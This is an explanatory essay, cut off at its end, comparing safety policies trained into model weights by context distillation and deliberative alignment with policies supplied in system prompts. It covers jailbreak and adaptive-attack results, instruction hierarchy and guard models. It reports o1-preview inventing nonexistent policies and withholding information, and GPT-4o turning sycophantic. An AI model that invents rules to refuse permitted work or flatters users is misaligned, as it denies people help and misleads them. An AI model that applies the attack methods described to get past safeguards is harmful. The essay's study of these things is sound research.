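# Safety policies trained into a model's weights versus safety policies supplied in the prompt: which lasts longer under fine-tuning and attack

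## Two places to keep a safety policy, and who can tamper with each

A safety policy for a language model is a set of written rules for which requests the model should refuse, answer in part or answer in full. Companies that build chat assistants write such policies for subjects like weapons, fraud, self-harm and private data. To make the model follow a policy, a developer can train the behavior into the model and drop the text, send the text with every request, or do both. The choice matters because other people later retrain and attack the model, and these arrangements fail in different ways.

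*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior that will serve as an example throughout. When a user asks about the tactics of car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods and nothing more specific. It can explain why thieves like keyless cars, but it should not give the steps for starting a particular car without its key. The model should decline to give even permitted information once a user states a clear intent to do harm.

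A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by drawing one token at a time. Training changes the weights but ordinary use does not, so any other influence on an answer has to come from the context, the text the model receives for that request. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which the developer or operator puts before the user's message and the user normally does not see. System prompts typically set the model's role, task, output format and safety guidelines, according to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models rank conflicting instructions.

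If the policy is supplied in the prompt, the car-theft rule is a sentence in that system prompt. Anyone who controls the prompt can read, reword or delete the rule, and the change applies from the next answer. If the policy is distilled, the developer has changed the model's weights so that it will probably refuse a request for theft instructions but not a request for an overview. There is no sentence to edit or delete, but anyone able to train the model further can change the weights again.

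### Context distillation

Context distillation is the standard way to move a policy from the prompt into the weights. It trains a model to answer without the policy in its prompt as it, or a teacher model, would answer with the policy there. For the car-theft rule, it works as follows.

1. Collect requests that the rule bears on, some of them permitted and some not.
2. Put the rule in the system prompt, submit each request, and record the answers (or the probabilities behind them).
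3. Remove the rule, leaving pairs of bare request and policy-following answer.
4. Train the model on those pairs until it gives the same answers to the bare requests.

The method comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). With the user's request written separately from the answer, its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(θ) = average over requests x of KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

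Here C is the policy text, x is a request and y is a possible answer. The teacher p₀ is the model with its weights frozen, and p₀(y | C, x) is the probability it gives to answer y when the policy precedes the request. The student p_θ has weights θ, which training adjusts, and receives only the request. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for each answer to the student's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

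Suppose only two answers exist, refuse and comply, and the request is for instructions on stealing a car. With the policy in the prompt, the teacher refuses with probability 0.95. Without it, the student refuses with probability 0.40. The loss on this request is then

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.60) ≈ 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70

If training raises the student's refusal probability to 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.02, and at 0.95 it reaches zero. Each training update is proportional to the gap between the teacher's and student's refusal probabilities, which starts at 0.55 and shrinks as the student's probability rises.

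The example also shows two limits of distillation. First, the student learns to copy the prompted model's mistakes, so if the teacher complies one time in twenty, a perfect student will too. Second, the loss is averaged only over the requests that the developer collected. If all of them ask for theft instructions, the loss does not train the student to answer the harmless question about keyless cars, and the student may learn to refuse any request that mentions a car thief.

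Answers are long strings of tokens, so in practice the student is compared with the teacher one token at a time. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so Anthropic's researchers kept the teacher's fifty most probable tokens at each position and grouped the rest into a fifty-first category. A method that uses less memory is to sample whole answers from the teacher and train the student to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example answers. On average it has the same target, because the expected SFT loss equals the KL divergence plus a term for the teacher's own randomness, which does not depend on θ.

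Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the policy document were in its prompt, which is what a developer wants. Training on the document itself makes the model better at producing text like the document.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the method to any pair of prompts, a long one for the teacher and a short one for the student. Teacher and student begin with identical weights, so the student learns only from the difference between their prompts. On ten language tasks, the model scored 43.4 with full instructions in its context and 9.0 without them, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three quarters of the gain while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens. Snell and colleagues treat the prompted teacher as generally an upper bound on the student, which now looks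 too pessimistic. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distilled system prompts for a medical task and a safety-classification task, and three small open models all did better after ordinary context distillation than with the prompt in place (the paper's own variant trains on the student's answers instead of the teacher's). However, classifying hateful posts is a different task from refusing a persistent user, and these scores don't show how well a distilled policy withstands attack.

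### From Anthropic's prompt to deliberative alignment

The text that Anthropic distilled in 2021 consisted of fourteen example conversations rather than stated rules. In each one, an assistant behaved in a way the researchers considered helpful, honest and harmless. They put these conversations in the prompt of a model that had been pretrained on large amounts of text but had no assistant training. Such a model continues whatever document it is given, so after fourteen polite and truthful exchanges it is most likely to write another.

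A year later, the distilled version was in practical use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that a distilled model with 52 billion weights was the only one available when the project began, and that it performed much like the plain model with the conversations in its prompt. Crowdworkers talked to it and picked the better of two answers, or the more harmful one when their job was to provoke it, which produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. All the reinforcement learning (RL) that followed also started from distilled models. In RL, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts toward what scores well; here the scores came from a second model fitted to the crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues described distillation as "much more like simple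 prompting" and did not regard it as serious alignment training.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment applies the same removal trick to an actual rulebook, and to models that write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) lays out the procedure for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
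2. For each safety-related request, insert the relevant part of the safety specification in the system prompt and sample a chain of thought and an answer. The chain of thought refers to the specification.
3. Filter the samples with a judge model that has access to the specification.
4. Delete the system prompt from the data and run SFT on what remains: bare request in, reasoning and answer out.
5. Run RL, with a reward model that also has the specification and scores each answer against it.

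With step 3, the student no longer copies every lapse of the teacher, which was one weakness of plain distillation. Step 2 makes the reasoning part of the training target, whereas the 2021 method trained the student only to answer as the prompted model did. On a request about car theft, the model should therefore first recall that overviews are allowed and instructions are not, and then apply that rule without having it in its context. OpenAI contrasts this with earlier methods in which developers used the written specification only to label or score answers, so the model never learned the text itself.

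Yuan and colleagues describe the successor that OpenAI built into GPT-5. It keeps the pipeline but trains the model to choose among three responses instead of just complying or refusing: a direct answer, a high-level answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that offers a helpful alternative. In the RL stage, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. With invented scores for the earlier request for theft instructions, full instructions get s = 0, so their reward is 0 regardless of helpfulness. A curt refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.2 gets 0.2. A refusal that also explains how owners can protect a keyless car might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The policy text is in the sampling prompt and the graders throughout training, but is absent once the model is deployed.

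### A prompt works only on a model trained to obey it

Both arrangements depend on the weights. The car-theft rule in a system prompt affects the answer only if training has taught the model to follow such rules, and to give them priority over a user's later message to ignore them. The weights therefore hold a general habit of obeying system prompts, and the prompt supplies the particular rule. With a distilled policy, the weights hold the rule as well.

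Models had to be trained to give the system prompt priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from an untrusted user or a web page. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model break its safety policy, rose by more than 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The trained model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

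They made part of that data by context distillation. For tasks like summarizing a passage, they wanted the model to treat any commands inside the passage as mere text. They wrote a system message with that instruction, generated answers with it in place, discarded those where the planted command had worked anyway, and trained the model on the rest without the message. Part of the habit that makes prompts effective was therefore trained into the weights the same way a distilled safety policy is.

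Without enough of this training, models only weakly prioritize the system prompt over the user. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on system prompt instructions that conflicted with the user's. Given one constraint at a time, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the constraints conflicted, GPT-4o followed the system prompt's in 40.8% of responses on average, the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 45.8%, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights in 16.4%. Neither size nor general skill at following instructions made models prioritize the system prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also reports that developers typically enforce this hierarchy through dedicated alignment training, and that it has proved brittle in evaluations of commercial models.

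Training has since improved these results considerably. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used RL against an attacker that kept generating new conflicts, and raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Unsafe behavior on general safety evaluations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and helpfulness rose. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists safety policies in system messages among the instructions that a model must learn to prioritize. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 99.99% on the company's automated tests of users trying to override system or developer instructions. The failures in *Control Illusion* therefore describe models of early 2025 and should not be read as a fixed property of prompts. Together, these results support the view that a policy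 in the prompt depends on the model's weights, since better training gave the prompt more influence over the model's behavior.

Anthropic's fourteen conversations complicate this claim because they worked on a model that nobody had trained to obey anything. The model continued the pattern in the conversations, using what it had learned in pretraining, but nothing gave them authority over a user who later set a different pattern. A written rule that must still hold when a user argues against it needs more than the model's tendency to continue patterns.

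Some current designs fall between the two arrangements. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter boundaries when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and a more conservative refusal boundary when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The weights hold more than one version of the policy, and information about the user determines which one applies. Distilled and prompt-supplied policies therefore differ by degree, according to how much of the rule is in the weights rather than supplied with the request.

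Deleting the prompt removes a rule supplied there but doesn't affect one trained into the weights. Damage to the weights can weaken both, because a prompt-supplied rule works only if the model has learned to follow system prompts. It may not weaken them equally, since the model follows system prompts in almost every kind of use, while a rule about car theft rarely applies. Experiments are needed to show whether the general habit outlasts the specific rule under further training.

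### Who can reach what

Wallace and colleagues count three parties in a typical application: the builder, who writes the system message; the user; and third parties, whose text arrives through web pages or other tools. This list is enough for studying attacks through the context, but a study of how long a policy lasts must also include the people who can alter the model. The table lists four positions, from least to most power.

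| Party | Policy text in the system prompt | Policy behavior in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Normally cannot see it, but may coax the model into disclosing it. Cannot edit or delete it. Can add text that contradicts it. | Cannot inspect or change it. Can search for requests on which it fails. |
| Operator who writes the prompt | Can read, rewrite or delete it. | Cannot change it. Can write instructions that push against it. |
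| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Usually writes the prompt too, and then has all the operator's powers. | Can change it by submitting training examples, subject to the provider's checks. Never holds the weights. |
| Holder of downloadable weights | Full control, including running the model with no system prompt. | Can retrain or edit it at will, with no provider in between. |

The third row covers downstream fine-tuning, in which a customer further trains an already aligned model for their own task. The customer may only want a model that writes better insurance letters, in which case any harm to the safety policy is accidental. A customer who weakens a distilled policy by accident has no reason to delete a safety prompt, so the prompt could still help, even though a hostile customer could easily remove it.

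Deployments can have more layers than the second row suggests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five: the platform's governing rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. A company that hosts the model can put a safety policy in a platform layer, where operators and fine-tuning customers can't delete it. This only works while the company runs the model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model themselves and choose what goes into every layer.

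A policy trained into the weights has a clear advantage over one in the prompt when the operator would rather not have a policy. Neither can constrain a determined person who has the weights on their own machine. The dispute is over which holds up better against chat users and fine-tuning customers, who fall between these two cases.

### Measuring failure

Researchers usually measure how badly a policy fails by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. HarmBench, a widely used collection, contains 400 harmful requests, so a model that gives harmful answers to 60 of them has an ASR of 15%. The judge that decides which answers are harmful is usually another language model with a scoring rubric. A strict judge and a lenient one can produce quite different rates for the same answers, so an ASR means little unless the reader knows which judge and threshold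 were used.

Whether a safety policy holds also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts tries each attack once, while an adaptive attack targets the particular defended model and adjusts to its answers. In its multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the defense as successful for a budget of n attempts only if all n fail. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is about 64%.

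The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model refuses requests that the policy allows. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a low ASR is informative only alongside an over-refusal rate. XSTest tests for over-refusal with a set of 450 requests that pairs harmless questions that look alarming with unsafe ones that resemble them.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, show why the pair of numbers matters for prompts in particular. They use signal detection theory from psychology, which separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Discriminability is d′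 = z(H) − z(F). The response criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If a stern system prompt raises those rates to 95% and 18%, half as many unsafe requests get through, but d′ is still 2.56 and only c changes, to about −0.36. The prompt makes the model more likely to refuse both a car thief and a worried owner, but no better at telling them apart.

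Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They crossed eight types of safety-related system prompt with three levels of clarity. Prompt type accounted for about 29% of the variation in the criterion (how readily a model refuses) that other factors left unexplained. For discriminability (how well a model judges which requests to refuse), the corresponding figures were 8% for prompt type and 91% for the choice of model. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Clearer prompts made models readier to refuse but did not reliably improve their discriminability.

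Three features of the study limit how far this finding generalizes. Because of cost, the study tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, so the finding rests mostly on ten open models. The prompts also stated only a priority, at most with some conditions and a default for doubtful cases. A full policy that spells out which car-theft questions are fine gives a model more information for telling harmful requests from harmless ones than an instruction to put safety first, and it might do better on d′. Finally, the analysis groups all non-refusals together, so it would not distinguish the broad overview that the car-theft rule calls for from a complete set of instructions.

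## The case for training the policy into the weights

A policy in the system prompt affects only the requests that include it. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for car owners and writes a prompt about brake pads and oil changes. If nobody thinks to include a rule about car theft, a model without a distilled policy has no rule to follow when a user asks about it. Other requests, such as bare questions sent by a script, arrive with no system prompt at all. A distilled policy covers all of these cases. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* adds that system prompts are not a "permanent" part of the model and that users can often get around them.

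Operators may also write prompts that weaken the policy on purpose. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) warned that developers could circumvent the model's guardrails through the custom message they can attach to every request. It therefore trained o1 to rank OpenAI's system messages above developers' messages. When the two conflicted, o1 followed the system message in 80% of tests, and GPT-4o did so in 74%. These failure rates gave model developers good reason not to rely on messages for their core rules. The argument is weaker now that newer models rank instructions far more reliably.

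Supporters also point out that once a policy is distilled, users have no written rule to quote back at the model or to claim an exception from. In online notes on context distillation, saurabhiit2007 overstates this advantage by claiming that attackers cannot override safety behavior in the weights by manipulating the context. Every jailbreak manipulates the context, and some succeed against distilled policies. Experiments are needed to measure how much removing the text hinders attackers.

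### Recalling the rule without the text

OpenAI attributes many safety failures to earlier training methods, which made models answer instantly, even in borderline cases, and infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples. A model trained on thousands of answered and refused questions about car theft, for example, has to guess which new ones to refuse. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems by teaching a model the rules themselves and training it to reason about them before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as models that are "right for the right reasons". They also argue that the method is practical because it needs no human-written answers, which fewer people are qualified to write as models improve.

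In an example published by OpenAI, o1 recalled a safety policy whose text was not in its context. A user had encoded a request for payment methods that the police could not trace, and added instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, recognized the trick, went through the relevant policy and refused.

A model can also recall a rule that does not exist. OpenAI used a GPT-4o monitor to look for deception in 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. In 91 of them, or 0.09%, the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application after reasoning that helping would be cheating. The rate is approximate because the monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set. If it held in ordinary use, a service with a million requests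 a day would wrongly withhold information about 900 times a day. A model with the policy in its prompt can also misread a rule, but it can check the text.

### What the prompt costs

A policy that covers many subjects in useful detail is long, and if it is supplied in the prompt, the model has to process all of it on every request. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) write in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this slows answers and may cause the model to miss the relevant instruction.

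If a service handles one million requests a day, a 7,000-token policy in each prompt adds 7 billion input tokens daily. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, that costs $7,000 a day, or about $2.6 million a year.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. Since the policy is identical each time and comes first, the provider can store the model's intermediate computations for it and reuse them. Suppose that 95% of requests find the stored copy and that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (both figures are assumptions). The average policy token then costs

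0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

of the full price. The bill falls to $1,015 a day, or about $370,000 a year.

Distillation instead costs money upfront and again whenever the policy changes. If each round of retraining and testing costs $100,000, the savings cover it in about two weeks compared with an uncached prompt and about fourteen weeks compared with a cached one. A company that revises its policy every month would therefore spend less by caching the prompt.

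Recall also costs money, because a reasoning model writes tokens to do it. If the model writes 200 tokens to restate the car-theft rule, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, that recall costs 0.10 cents, while reading the entire cached policy costs 0.07 cents. The saving comes from all the other requests, such as a question about oil changes, which should need little or no recall but would still carry 7,000 extra tokens if the policy were in the prompt.

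Caching also doesn't free space in the context window. The policy would fill most of an 8,000-token window on a small model, but less than 1% of a million-token window. Saving tokens is therefore a good reason to distill a stable policy into the weights when volume is high or the model is small, but a fairly weak one otherwise.

### OpenAI's results from 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public benchmarks. XSTest measures over-refusal, and StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with common jailbreak techniques from the research literature. OpenAI scored StrongREJECT by goodness@0.1, the model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. If testers try twenty techniques on a request, only the two most effective count. A model that resists eighteen and fails completely against the other two scores zero on that request,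 although its ASR over all twenty is only 10%.

By these measures, the o1 models combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless questions better than the other three. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* put o1's score on OpenAI's chart of the results at only about 95%, and said that the method had not fully solved even ordinary chat refusals.

The system card gives exact figures for o1 and GPT-4o on related tests. An automated grader checked whether each model's answers to harmful requests were safe under OpenAI's policy, and whether the model complied with harmless requests.

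| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| Safe answers, harder "challenge" requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe answers, toxic conversations from real ChatGPT use | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe answers, harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

The largest safety gain is on the challenge set, where unsafe answers fell from 28.7% to 8%. The gain on XSTest is small, and o1-preview had scored higher, at 97.6%. On the image tests, o1's safety score fell three points, but it answered twice as many harmless requests. If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, discriminability (d′) on these tests rises from about 2.3 to 3.5. So o1 was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, an improvement that safety prompts mostly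 failed to produce in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments.

It is much less clear that distillation produced o1's results. All three baselines were different models, and o1 differed from GPT-4o both in how it learned the policy and in reasoning before it answered. An informative baseline would be the same reasoning model with the specification in its prompt on every request. OpenAI uses such a model to generate the training data, but neither the announcement nor the system card reports its score.

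The tested attacks were also easier than the ones o1 would later face. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the method worked well against jailbreaks in practice, but noted that the tested jailbreaks had essentially been designed for models trained without it. He expected new attacks aimed at o1's chain of thought. Even the strict goodness@0.1 metric is limited to the most effective techniques from a fixed list.

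### What a distilled student keeps from its original weights

Pathmanathan and Huang studied deliberative alignment on models small enough to examine from the inside. Their seven teachers were open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Their six students were chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights that had not been trained as reasoning models. The researchers followed OpenAI's procedure, except that separate teachers wrote the reasoning and answers. Their policy covered areas such as violence, privacy and crime. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 filtered the teachers' answers and later judged the students' answers, so its classifications affect the attack success rates below through both the training data and the scoring.

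Results varied widely with the teacher, and a larger teacher was not reliably better. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter student had an attack success rate of 29.7% on StrongREJECT. The rate fell to 4.4% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but rose to 44.4% with QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter teacher. For a one-billion-parameter Llama student, the rate rose from 24.9% to 45.0% with the largest teacher.

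Successful students still failed on some harmful requests. To find out why, the researchers sampled eight answers to each request instead of one. For a significant fraction of the failed requests, more than half of the answers were safe, so the students could answer these requests safely but did not do so consistently. Similarly, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that sampling more answers and keeping the best considerably improved the safety of models trained simply to refuse.

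This inconsistency helps attackers because they can repeat a request. Suppose each answer independently has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The chance that most of eight answers are unsafe is only about 1%, so the model appears to have learned the rule. But a user who asks eight times has an 83% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each distilled student with the same student before distillation. Their first measure was the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, averaged over the tokens of a request and its answer:

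D = (1/L) × sum over positions l of KL( p_after(· | t_<l) ‖ p_before(· | t_<l) )

Here L is the number of tokens, and t_<l is the tokens before position l. A low D means distillation barely changed the student's predictions on that text. Unsafe answers had a lower average D than safe ones, which suggests the unsafe answers came from behavior the student already had.

The averaging makes D noisy, since most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety. The second measure, latent similarity, uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each layer. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the answer, before and after distillation, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

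S = (h_after · h_before) / (|h_after| × |h_before|)

S is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It was higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones, and it separated them more clearly than D did.

To test whether the measure was useful, the researchers had each student write eight answers and kept the one with the lowest S. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced ASR by 28.2% on DAN (a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, averaged over all pairs of teacher and student. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised ASR by 46% to 87%, so the unsafe answers were evidently not the ones in which it was least confident.

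The selection also lowered accuracy by 7.6% on grade-school math problems and 11.4% on general knowledge. Part of the effect may simply come from how the students learned to refuse. Distillation taught them to write reasoned refusals, so refusals are where their activations should have changed most, and a low S may partly just identify a refusal. The experiments did not measure over-refusal, which would have helped to settle this. But the same selection did almost nothing for ordinary chat models compared with their pretrained versions, reducing ASR by 2.3% at most. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the inconsistency may be a by-product of adding reasoning to a model that lacked it.

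### The best reply

Defenders of distillation can reasonably object that these student models received a weak version of the training. Most learned from the reasoning of a different, larger model, and all were trained through a small set of added weights rather than fully retrained. OpenAI's method samples the reasoning from the same model it trains, then applies RL on a large scale. But RL did not remove the problem in the small models, where selecting answers by latent similarity still reduced the attack success rate by 22% to 48% after the RL stage.

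Distillation removes some of a student model's unsafe tendencies, even if it leaves others. A student that receives the policy in its system prompt keeps its original weights, with every unsafe tendency intact, and relies on the text to hold those tendencies back each time. Supporters of training the policy into the weights can therefore argue that leftover unsafe behavior is no reason to prefer a prompt.

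Pathmanathan and Huang's results under an adaptive attack support training the policy into the weights. A second language model rewrote each harmful request in response to the student's answers, for up to eight rounds. Distillation lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% against the 7-billion-weight Qwen student and from 88% to 68% against the 1-billion-weight Llama student. However, the undistilled students had no policy in their prompts, so these figures compare a distilled policy with no policy.

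## The case for supplying the policy with every request

Supporters of prompt-supplied policies usually start from the fact that policies change. New scams appear, laws differ between countries, and a children's storytelling app needs different rules from a coding assistant. Training is often effective, as Zhang, Li and colleagues concede in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), but repeating it for every new rule and application is expensive.

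Much of the case comes from content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the older way of automating this work, in which policy staff write guidelines, annotators label posts by them, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. When the guidelines change, relabeling the old posts is often impractical. If a language model receives the guidelines in its prompt, the staff can edit the text and skip the labeling and training.

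OpenAI also argues that supplying the policy improves accuracy. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained on labels "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. A model with the car-theft rule in its prompt receives the exact wording, including the permission to give a broad overview. The argument is weaker against deliberative alignment, which trains the model on reasoning that refers to the specification. But that model still has to recall the specification from memory, and o1-preview sometimes recalled policies that did not exist.

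Auditors can also read the policy in force today and compare it with last month's. OpenAI and ROOST, an organization that builds open safety tools, recommend in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that operators have the model cite the rules behind each decision, which leaves a record to check. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) criticizes built-in safety because developers typically describe its principles vaguely and the organizations that deploy the models have no control over them. The text of a supplied policy only shows what the operator asked for, so auditors still have to test whether the model complies.

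### A rule changes on Monday

Suppose the policy lets a model list the places where car owners usually hide GPS trackers, because this is common knowledge. The operator then learns that thieves are using these answers to find and remove trackers, and changes the policy so that the model may explain what a tracker does but may not list hiding places.

| Step | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the weights |
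|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Draft the new sentence and a few borderline examples. | The same. |
| Prepare data | Nothing to do. | Collect requests about trackers, including harmless ones. Generate answers with the new rule in the prompt and filter them. Remove old training examples that list hiding places. |
| Train | Nothing to do. | Fine-tune the model, possibly with another round of RL. |
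| Test | Try the new text on tracker questions and a sample of other requests. | Run the same tests, plus the full set for a new model version, because training can change unrelated behavior. |
| Release | Replace the text. The next request carries it. | Move the service to the new weights. Anyone who downloaded the old ones keeps the old rule. |

Supplying the policy in the prompt saves the time that data preparation, training and a full model release would take. The operator must still write, evaluate and trial the new prompt, and Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that these steps determine how fast a moderation policy can change. An operator can have the tracker rule running within minutes only by postponing most of the tests.

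In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

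That case favored the weights because the replacement model already existed, whereas a new rule about trackers would first require new training. However, the prompt change was only a partial remedy, and OpenAI still replaced the model.

### Guard models that take a policy as input

Policies are quickest to update in guard models, which label messages instead of answering them. An operator runs one on the user's request, the assistant's answer or both, and blocks whatever it flags. Many guard models have a fixed list of harm categories in their weights. Llama Guard 4, for instance, applies its own categories by default, but an operator can override them in the prompt, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). The same paper describes Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard trained to work with changing policies. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 guard also accepts a custom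 policy, and according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), it can write out its reasoning for operators who want to review a decision.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable guard models, in October 2025. The operator puts a policy in the system prompt and the content to check in the user's message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then labels the content. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, using RL that rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgments under a given policy. The training therefore teaches the model to apply policies, and the operator can change the policy at any time.

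When OpenAI launches a product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. Safety Reasoner lets it make these changes faster than it could by retraining a classifier. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

To measure how well the models apply supplied rules, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores:

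| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the guard training | 32.5% |

Training in how to apply a policy raised the larger open model's score by about 14 points, putting it ahead of the much stronger gpt-5-thinking. The scores look low partly because the test requires a model to get every policy right. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

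OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, even though they never receive the policy text. This counts against the accuracy argument for supplying the policy. When a rule is stable and has plenty of examples, a trained classifier may apply it more accurately.

### Does reasoning help a guard apply unfamiliar rules?

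Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested this at Nvidia. They trained two guards from the same Llama model with eight billion weights, using the same labeled conversations. One learned to give the label directly, while the other first learned to reproduce reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They then gave both guards custom policies that were not in the training data and scored the results by F1. This score combines the share of flagged messages that are really harmful with the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, and its maximum is 1.

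The reasoning guard averaged an F1 of 0.878 on custom policies, compared with 0.845 for the direct guard. The paper reports a general advantage of 3 to 4 percentage points for reasoning. Nearly all of that gain came from CoSA, one of the two test sets, where policies can contradict ordinary safety rules by allowing content such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script. Reasoning raised F1 on CoSA from 0.818 to 0.882. The gain was only half a point on the other set, whose categories overlapped with the training data. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the supplied rule conflicts with what the model learned in training, which is the most important case for someone who wants to change the rules.

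WildGuard, an older guard, does not take a policy as input. It scored 0.832 on standard safety tests and 0.688 on the custom ones. It also has a different base model, so the missing policy may not explain the whole drop.

Reasoning raised the average time per message by 171%, from 0.019 to about 0.05 seconds. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 35%, but the score on custom policies fell to 0.854, losing most of the gain. The experiments covered only English and two small base models, so the size of the advantage may differ in other languages and models.

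### Reasoning about a scenario's rules before answering

An assistant has a harder job than a guard because it must also write something useful. Zhang and colleagues built the SpecBench benchmark to test this, with 1,500 requests in five scenarios: children's stories, health education, travel planning, coding and biochemical procedures. Each scenario has about twenty rules, roughly half on safety and half on qualities such as format and content. They put the rules in the prompt and rewrote the unsafe requests to disguise their intent. GPT-4.1 then judged each answer against each rule.

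An answer's score is

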